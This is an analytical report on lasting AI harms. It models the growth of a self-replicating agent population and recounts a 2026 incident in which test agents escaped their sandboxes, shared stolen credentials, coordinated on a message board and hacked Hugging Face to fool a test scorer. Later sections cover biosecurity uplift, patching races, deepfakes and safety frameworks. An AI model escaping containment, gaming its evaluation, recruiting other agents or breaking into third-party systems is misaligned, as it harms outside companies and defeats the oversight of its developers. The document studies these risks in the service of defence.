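Here e is a copy's daily earnings, c is its daily running cost, s is the cost of starting another copy, and d is the share of copies that defenders shut down each day. A copy lasts 1/d days on average. As with a disease, the population grows only if R is above 1.

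Air and colleagues put the rent for a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour. At $2, a copy costs $48 a day to run. Suppose it earns $60 a day and starting another copy costs $120. It then saves $12 a day and can start a new copy every ten days, so the population shrinks only if defenders shut down more than 10% of copies a day. If they shut down 5% a day, the average copy lasts 20 days and starts two others, so R is 2 and the population doubles about every two weeks. If they shut down 20% a day, the average copy lasts five days, R is 0.5 and the population halves about every week.

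Small changes in income matter just as much. If earnings fell from $60 to $54 a day, each copy would save half as much, and shutting down 5% of copies a day would be enough to stop the growth. If earnings fell below $48, a copy couldn't pay its rent, and the population would die out even if nobody looked for it. Banks and payment companies could therefore contain such a population by cutting its income, without finding its machines. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which examines agents that fund themselves, gives the same two conditions: revenue has to cover costs, and new copies have to appear faster than others are taken down.

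The tests by AISI, Fudan and Palisade did not measure how much an agent could earn over several months or how quickly anyone would find it. METR's argument makes a large population of agents plausible, but modest differences in earnings or detection time could change that conclusion. Agents that made money through fraud would also compete with human criminals and attract more investigators as they multiplied.

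The calculation is different for stolen machines because there is no rent to cover. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes for each replication, and Air and colleagues cite ten days as the median time companies take to detect an intruder. If a copy took over just one suitable server a day and lasted ten days, R, the number of new copies each copy makes, would be 10. The number of vulnerable servers would then limit the spread, as it did for worms.

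R might also depend on how many copies there already are. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) argues that collaboration means a population must reach a certain size before it takes off. If so, a few copies might die out where a larger group would grow, and shutting down copies early would help much more than shutting them down later.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a well-defended company without anyone asking them to. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model trained for persistence and teamwork, which it never meant to release. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from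 a shared internal store. The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.

The warnings began in May, when agents in training started leaving each other notes in the software store. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the ExploitGym agents, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents' activity disabled the store on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, fixed the problems it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.

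On 8 July agents found a new way to leave messages and reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. Several worked out that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tests. On 10 July one found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them with the others. On 11 July agents began running commands on Hugging Face's systems. Within 13 hours they had gone from access to one data-processing worker to administrator-level access on several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 such workers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

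OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on another company, for the sake of a test score. OpenAI (2026) had first said that the models were trying to get the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

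### How the two companies responded

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring system uses a language model to pick out real threats among routine alerts, and that several alerts taken together revealed the break-in. The company closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When it made the incident public on 16 July, it still didn't know whose agents had broken in or which model they used.

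To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first tried leading hosted models, but the requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

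This is a good example of the defensive benefit that supporters of open weights claim. Defenders may not always need open weights, because a provider could exempt approved defenders from its filters, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. But a company without approval when an attack starts may lose hours or days getting it, so Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines.

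OpenAI took longer to realise what had happened. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later its monitoring flagged agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down a version it had missed.

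OpenAI therefore took nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's systems to begin containing its own agents, and 18 days to shut down the last version. Hugging Face had acted within days, and OpenAI credits it with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. But Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had already ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they identified. The agents had also found little that would help them cheat. It is unclear how much of the attack the defenders stopped and how much ended on its own.

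### What the intrusion says about replication

The agents met some of the requirements for autonomous replication. They took over other people's computers, created accounts to keep their access, and got around OpenAI's repairs within days. The targets were a real company's monitored systems, so the "soft jelly" objection to Palisade's break-ins is much weaker than it was in May.

But this unauthorised access was not sustained replication, because the models kept running on OpenAI's hardware and at OpenAI's expense. The agents did not have to move a large model to a stolen machine and keep it running there. Small control programs on Hugging Face's systems carried out the agents' commands, but those programs were useless without a model to direct them. OpenAI could end the agents' activity by switching off the models, but that would not have stopped Palisade's chain of independent copies.

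The intrusion is stronger evidence about sandboxes. Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments, and that researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. In later tests, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software it uses in its products. These results are preliminary and offer little reassurance about tests in which a company deliberately removes safeguards.

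### Instructions that spread between agents

An agent's behaviour depends on the text it reads as well as on its weights. If one agent writes a message that other agents act on and pass along, harmful activity can spread while every model stays where it is. A message takes up almost no space, needs no accelerators of its own, and runs on computing power that the receiving agents' owners pay for. Spreading this way therefore avoids most of the obstacles to copying a model.

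In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated a small version of this kind of spread. Air and colleagues describe it as a self-spreading prompt that moved between AI-powered applications through the stored documents those applications consulted.

The Hugging Face intrusion is evidence on a larger scale. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the message board and sent over a thousand messages. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined it. Their recorded reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help their "peers".

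One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found nine had received work that originated with that agent. Some agents recruited others that had little working time left and persuaded them to run experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own test results.

This growth is not a sound basis for calculating a reproduction number. Many agents found the board because they were stuck on impossible tasks and searching for a way out, and OpenAI launched new batches of agents during the attack. Some also ran on a model that had practised this kind of communication in training. Agents built on other companies' models might have ignored the messages.

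Stopping the agents didn't remove what they had written. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on another OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access. To contain this kind of spread, responders have to stop the agents and clean the places where agents read and write.

OpenAI could do both because it owned the software store and hosted the models. On the public internet, a provider could still block a known message for every agent that uses models it hosts, but not for agents that run on downloaded weights or another company's models. The provider might also soon fail to recognise the message, because language models can reword an instruction each time they pass it on.

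## Which harms continue after the model itself is switched off?

The keys and code that OpenAI's agents left in a software store would have worked just as well for later agents if OpenAI had already switched off the model that produced them. Withdrawing a model stops it from producing anything new, but it doesn't undo what the model has already helped people do. How long the harm lasts depends on what carries it:

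| What carries the effect | Main remedy | How long the remedy takes | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge a person has gained | None for the knowledge itself, only controls on materials and equipment | The controls have to exist beforehand | The skill, which the person can teach to others |
| A physical agent, such as a virus | Isolation, treatment and vaccines | Days for isolation, often a year or more for a new vaccine | Deaths, lasting illness and perhaps the agent itself |
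| A compromised computer system | Removing the intruder and restoring from backups | Hours to weeks | Losses from the outage, and any hidden access the clean-up missed |
| Stolen data | Replacing passwords and keys | Hours to days once someone notices | Copies of everything nobody can replace, such as medical records |
| A published software flaw | A patch | Often weeks | Machines that nobody patches |
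| Circulating content, such as sexual deepfakes | Takedowns and automatic matching of known images | Hours to days on each site | Private copies, and sites that ignore requests |

One misuse can cause several harms that continue after the model is switched off. Suppose a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a clinic's booking software, breaks in, copies the patient records and posts them online. A patch would fix the flaw, but the clinic would still have to remove the intruder, and neither step would make the records private again.

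*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* groups the responses to a capability that has already spread into three kinds: avoiding harmful use, defending against the initial harm, and remedying its later impact. With a scam email, for example, the threat of prosecution might deter the sender, a spam filter might stop the message, and a bank might refund the victim. A model's refusals and a provider's controls act before any of this. Once the model's answer has reached the user, those refusals and controls can't change what the user knows, has built or has sent to other people.

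### How much do models help people in the laboratory?

Someone who learns laboratory skills from a model keeps them after the model is gone, so how much people learn matters a great deal. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work or told them which materials to choose. The tasks modelled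 making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

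So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. This is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do, but it does not rule out a substantial effect.

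A common explanation for such results is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by doing the work and find hard to put into words. This fits with both groups in the trial rating YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. But researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND read the participants' conversations with the models and found a simpler problem as well, which was that the models often gave wrong advice. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), also reports that models from 2026 are more accurate. Better advice doesn't guarantee a finished experiment, and the reanalysis did not test new novices, but the trial's null result is still weak evidence about current models.

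Models help much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no language models. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so most answers were still wrong.

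Two other findings in this study are less reassuring. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models alone also often did better than novices using them, so people might gain a good deal just by learning to use the same models well.

Lack of laboratory experience may also be a weaker barrier than it seems. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, more than half of the novices learned to grow cells without any AI, which the researchers had not expected.

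Automation could reduce the need for those skills. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some breakdowns. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals, and they don't show that a novice could do dangerous work there.

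Studies of novices also leave out experts, who already have the skills that novices lack. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents let experts test and improve far more designs than before. A model that barely helps novices might still help a trained biologist do something new.

### What stands between knowledge and an outbreak

Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, but an attacker would have to obtain them. Companies that make custom DNA can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the customer learned from a textbook, a hosted model or downloaded weights, so it still works after a developer loses control of a model. But it covers only orders placed with companies that screen, and it can't stop someone who already has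 a sample of the organism.

Screening is also much more useful against some attackers than others. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but it mostly can't stop a state programme, which other countries have to deter instead.

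Several barriers can work well together even when each is imperfect. If three independent barriers each stop 80% of attempts, fewer than 1% get past all three. However, a capable model may help at every barrier. If each one then stops only 60%, about 6% of attempts get through, eight times as many. Modest help at each step can therefore matter more than it appears to in tests of a single step. Real barriers also aren't independent, since someone skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next.

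Once a pathogen is spreading among people, controls on DNA orders can no longer help, and health services have to rely on isolation, treatment and vaccines. Several governments stockpile smallpox vaccine, which they could start giving to people within days. A vaccine for a new disease would take much longer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, almost eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and the UK's approval of the first vaccine to complete a large trial in the UK or the United States. That was exceptionally fast, but until a vaccine is ready, health services have to slow the outbreak by isolating people, which is hard if the disease spreads before symptoms appear.

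### The race between exploitation and patching

A model that finds a software flaw can help whoever learns of the flaw first. If the software's developers learn of it first, they can prepare a patch before announcing it. But attackers learn from the announcement that the flaw exists, and they can compare the old and new versions of the software to find it. They can then try to exploit it on systems where the patch hasn't been installed yet.

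For a machine that eventually gets the patch, the period of danger is roughly:

time exposed = time until the patch is installed − time until attackers can exploit the flaw

If an organisation takes 43 days to install a patch and attackers need 20 days to exploit the flaw, the organisation is exposed for 23 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 42 days. Cutting the attackers' time further, to one hour, adds less than a day, because the exposure cannot exceed the 43 days the patch takes. If the organisation could install the patch in five days, it would be exposed for less than five days however fast the attackers were.

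The 43-day figure comes from the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual report on data breaches, as quoted by Eclypsium, a security company. It is the median time organisations took to fix critical flaws completely in 2025, up from 32 days a year earlier. The figure covers flaws in a US government catalogue, which lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38%. The median presumably covers only completed repairs, so it makes patching look faster than it was.

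Part of the reason is that organisations have more flaws to fix. Zafran's *Patches take weeks, exploits take hours* reports that, among more than 13,000 organisations Verizon studied, the median had 16 catalogued flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11. The share of flaws that organisations left entirely unfixed rose from 12% to 16%. Zafran sells security products and has an interest in alarming its readers, but Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* supports the concern, reporting that in 31% of breaches attackers got in by exploiting a flaw, the most common route.

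WannaCry appeared 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it, so an organisation that patched in 43 days would have been safe. If exploitation now takes hours, as Zafran's title states, the same organisation could be attacked weeks before it patched.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described both the fixing and the exploitation of software flaws. Martin (2026) reported on 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

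Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026) reports that the attackers combined software designed for authorised security tests with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. Faisal (*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, 2026) adds that some attacks caused downtime, while others gave the attackers access they could use later.

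The two statements are compatible, because none of the weaknesses in these attacks was new. AI was helping attackers find old mistakes faster, such as a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC thought standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that stealthier tools might follow.

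On 1 December, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, the NCSC went further and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). The median time to patch is 43 days, so most organisations are far slower than this. Disconnecting a system that doesn't need to be online is often easier than patching it quickly, and it also protects against undiscovered flaws.

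### Intruders and stolen data

A patch keeps new intruders out but doesn't remove one who is already inside. An organisation that misses a single stolen password during the clean-up may have to start again.

Some losses remain even after a perfect clean-up. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that an attack on a National Health Service supplier in June 2024 led hospitals to postpone 10,152 appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Hospitals can offer new dates, but some patients may have become sicker while they waited.

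The harm from stolen data can be harder to undo. In 2025 hackers attacked Morocco's National Social Security Fund and leaked the personal and financial details of nearly 2 million people. A bank can replace an account, but nobody can make a salary or a family connection secret again once strangers have copies of the data. POST presents both cases as examples of cyberattacks in general, not of AI misuse, but the harm would last just as long if a model had helped.

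### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic image or video that falsely shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. Making one requires a model for only a few minutes. The file can then spread between phones and websites without any model. Educated Guesswork argues that open models are already good enough for sophisticated users to produce such images.

Victims can ask sites to remove the images, and in the United States the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to comply with a valid request within 48 hours. Platforms can also store a digital fingerprint of a known image and block new uploads that match it. Matching works well against exact copies, less reliably against altered ones, and not at all in private chats that nobody scans. A harasser can also make a new image, which has no stored fingerprint.

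Some of the harm to the victim can't be undone. Colleagues or classmates who have seen the image can't unsee it, even if they know it is fake. Bengio and colleagues call the harm from such imagery well documented but found little systematic data on how common or severe it is, which makes it hard to tell how much takedowns help.

### The case for defending downstream

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society should put its main defences where attackers do harm, rather than inside models. They reason that whether a request is harmful depends on context the model often can't see. Someone planning a phishing attack might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then to write a persuasive email. Each task is innocent on its own. The same email could be used for marketing or fraud, so a model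 that refused to write it would fail many honest users. Spam filters, browsers that block fake login pages and trained staff can all stop the attack without judging the request.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue for resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. A resilient society prepares in advance, so that a shock, such as the theft of a model's weights, is less likely to cause harm and any harm is less severe. The alternative is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful models. They consider this hard to enforce, and brittle because it relies on a single barrier. If the weights leak or training becomes cheap, a society that has neglected its other defences has little protection.

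Software flaws are a good test of this argument because a remedy exists. The history of computer worms supports the argument, since patches and firewalls protected machines whatever tools attackers used. The NCSC's finding that standard practice would have stopped nearly all the recent attacks supports it too. Yet organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting.

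Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in 2025 that better tools for finding flaws tend to favour defenders, who can examine their own systems and fix what they find. The thousand Linux patches are a good example. But David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) adds that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that a hospital's own agent must avoid crashing the hospital's computers, a risk that an attacker's agent can take. Both views may be right about different stages of defence, since AI speeds up finding flaws and writing patches much more than it speeds up installing those patches on old equipment that has to keep running.

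Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They write that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and that existing programmes to help defenders are not enough. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing there. Their argument passes this test as a case for funding defence, but it does not show that the defence already exists.

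A contagious virus with no vaccine or effective treatment is a much harder test for downstream defences. Some are still available before an attack, and Kapoor and Narayanan recommend several, including better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. They point out that these measures work against any bioterrorist, with or without AI, so they consider bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk.

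That is a good reason to have these defences, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient. Suppose they stop 99% of serious attempts. With 10 attempts over some period, the expected number of successes is 0.1. If AI makes 50 people capable of a serious attempt instead of 10, and each makes one, the expected number rises to 0.5, even though the defences are as good as before. A successful phishing attack does limited damage and defenders can learn from it, but one successful attack with a virus that health services can't contain may be a catastrophe.

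If a harm has no remedy, resilience can't make it much less severe once it starts, so the defence depends entirely on making an attack less likely. Mirror bacteria would be the extreme example, because nobody could remove them from soils and oceans. Society would then depend heavily on a few barriers such as DNA screening, which is close to the brittleness that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise in nonproliferation. Restrictions on the model would add another barrier, even if they only worked for a while.

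Kapoor and Narayanan say that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, though they doubt it can gain more than a few months. They also acknowledge that the US government has a poor record of investing in resilience, because doing so requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. Some downstream remedies, such as security testing for hospitals, could in principle be ready within those months, but a vaccine against a virus that nobody has seen yet could not.

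## How do developers' safety frameworks and laws define harm that cannot be undone?

If a harm has no remedy, developers and lawmakers have to act before it happens, so they need a way to recognise such harms in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in its second version, has five criteria for this. The company tracks a capability closely only if the risk it creates meets all five:

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
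|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could bring about at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of about 2021 |
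| Instantaneous or irremediable | Severe harm that people feel at once, or that is inevitable because no feasible measure can remedy it |

OpenAI decided that three areas met the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too.

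### Too fast to stop or impossible to repair

A risk meets the fifth criterion if the harm is either immediate or impossible to repair. An attack on payment systems that costs $300 billion in a day meets it because the harm is immediate, even if engineers restore everything within a week. A virus that kills people over many months meets it if there is no treatment or vaccine, because the harm cannot be repaired. A steady rise in AI-written scams would probably not meet it, because banks have time to improve their checks and can refund victims.

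OpenAI's criterion concerns what follows once an "outcome" is "realized", so how much it adds depends on what "outcome" means. If the outcome is the deaths themselves, every threat that kills thousands of people meets the criterion, because nobody can reverse a death. If the outcome is the event that leads to the deaths, such as the release of a virus, meeting the criterion depends on whether anyone could still step in. The second reading fits better, since it would be odd to call harm "inevitable" after it had already happened.

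On that reading, OpenAI's criterion is close to a test of whether an effect can be contained. Slammer spread too fast for any human response, and mirror bacteria would have no workable remedy. Many dangerous cases lie between these two. An influenza pandemic takes months to peak, and scientists can make a vaccine, but it may arrive after most of the deaths. A remedy this late could be considered infeasible, but to apply the criterion that way, OpenAI would have to compare the speed of the harm with the speed of the response, and its framework contains no method for doing so. The framework's tests measure what the model can do, not how quickly health services or network operators could react.

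OpenAI comes closest to such a comparison in its Critical threshold for biology. A model reaches it if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. OpenAI says such a threat could kill millions, "with few available societal safeguards". A model can reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of AI progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeping this up for several months. OpenAI worries that new risks would then appear faster than its staff could find and reduce them.

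### Severe harms that fail the other criteria

A risk must meet all five criteria to be tracked, so OpenAI can leave an irreversible harm off the list when it can't measure the capability behind it. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. A nuclear explosion is instantaneous and irremediable, but in 2025 OpenAI made nuclear and radiological capabilities a "research category", which it studies without setting thresholds that hold up a release. Much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so the company can't fully study the risk. It also noted that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to obtain, which makes an attack less plausible. The second reason is better, because a lack of access to the evidence doesn't make the risk smaller. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about weapons.

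OpenAI also lists autonomous replication as a research category. It defines this as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, without using abilities from the tracked categories. The last condition excludes much of what researchers have tested. For example, Palisade's agents broke into servers before copying a model onto them, which would involve cybersecurity, a tracked category. Copies that rented their machines and funded themselves through fraud would fit the definition better.

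OpenAI left replication untracked because the accounts of how it would lead to severe harm (threat models) weren't mature enough. That was reasonable in April 2025. Since then, AISI and Palisade have shown that researchers can measure many of the steps in replication, so a lack of tests is now a weaker reason for leaving it untracked. It is still hard to show how a large number of copies would kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage without using cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI wrote that it could move replication to the tracked list as its understanding improved.

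A good argument for requiring measurability is that a threshold can't guide a decision about release if nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. But European rules for laboratories require the stricter measures when in doubt, while OpenAI's criteria put the burden of proof on those who think a risk belongs on the list.

OpenAI is more cautious within a tracked category. It reports treating some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

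### What OpenAI added in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new framework did not replace the earlier Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The new framework sets a much lower bar for severity than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses in a single incident. The dollar threshold is at least a hundred times lower. The new framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it thought many of the solutions had to come from society as a whole.

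OpenAI's new framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. None of their definitions requires the harm to be impossible to remedy. Reversibility enters through the definition of loss of control, which includes the inability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under this definition, being unable to recall a model is itself the risk, whatever damage follows. The highest of three tiers for this risk includes a model that can acquire resources and expand "against active countermeasures". OpenAI's legal framework therefore now covers something like autonomous replication, although the company calls most of these tiers exploratory.

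The new framework also describes a process for detecting, investigating and containing incidents, but gives no time limit for stopping one. OpenAI set more specific targets after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August 2026, it aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Meeting both targets would mean pausing the activity within an hour of detecting it, much faster than the nine days OpenAI took to start containing its agents in July. The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

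### Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's earlier framework influenced its five criteria. Meta's February 2025 version already included irreversibility, in the test "instantaneous or irremediable". The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, begins with capabilities that could lead to "severe, large-scale outcomes" in three areas: chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity and loss of control. This opening description is based on the size of the harm rather than whether anyone can repair it.

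Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, defined catastrophic risk as large-scale harm directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition had no separate test of reversibility. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review of those reports. Risk reports can include arguments that a harm would be permanent, and outside reviewers can challenge them, so irreversibility is an implied consideration rather than a condition that every tracked risk must meet.

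Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025) defines "critical capability levels" as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures to reduce it. The definition does not require the harm to be irreversible. However, the company matches the levels with recommendations for protecting the model's weights against theft. These recommendations make most sense if losing the weights is hard to reverse, so the framework addresses irreversibility only implicitly.

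A company can protect its model weights well without listing irreversibility as a criterion. The criterion matters more when someone has to choose between two risks of similar size. Under a framework based only on deaths and financial losses, there is no reason to treat an attack that defenders can stop partway through more leniently than one they can't stop.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. For a risk to be "systemic", it has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale from the model to the products and people that depend on it. The Code then lists six characteristics that contribute to systemic risk. Most have close parallels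 in the history of outbreaks and worms:

| Characteristic in the Code | Meaning | A parallel case |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent on capability | The risk grows with what the model can do | A worm that can also steal passwords |
| Dependent on reach | The risk grows with how widely people use the model | The number of machines with the same flaw |
| High velocity | Harm can occur quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can reduce it | Slammer's ten minutes |
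| Compounding or cascading | One risk can set off others | The losses of NotPetya victims' customers |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | The changes last, and repairing them takes extraordinary effort or isn't possible | A self-sustaining gene drive in the wild |
| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | One leaked hacking tool behind two worms |

This list covers containment better than OpenAI's fifth criterion. It includes how quickly harm occurs relative to the response, so it applies when a remedy exists but comes too late. It also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which suits harms that people can repair only slowly and with great difficulty.

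None of the six is required, though, and the Code gives no formula for combining them. A provider also has to assess four risks whatever their characteristics, the same four that OpenAI adopted in its second framework. The provider therefore has to assess cyberattacks and biological threats even if their harm could be undone. Irreversibility mainly matters when a provider decides whether to add another risk, such as damage to the environment.

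Tse and colleagues use almost the same language about open weights. They point out that a release is difficult or impossible to reverse, that decentralised distribution gives the models a wide audience, and that the models' capabilities are getting closer to the frontier. By this reasoning, publishing weights can make a risk more systemic even if the model's abilities stay the same.

The AI Act also uses irreversibility in its definition of a serious incident, which includes a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. Engineers can eventually restore nearly all infrastructure, so on a literal reading even a three-week power cut might not qualify. It would qualify if someone died, because the definition lists deaths and serious harm to health separately. Irreversibility is too demanding a condition for reporting an incident, because by the time anyone knows that a disruption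 is permanent, a report is of little use for containing it.

The Act also lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider can comply fully only if it hosts the model. For copies that people have already downloaded, someone else may be held responsible. Tse and colleagues explain that a company that modifies a model can become its provider if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This rule is harder to enforce against an anonymous account that uploads a version without safeguards than against an identifiable company in Europe.

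### California and New York

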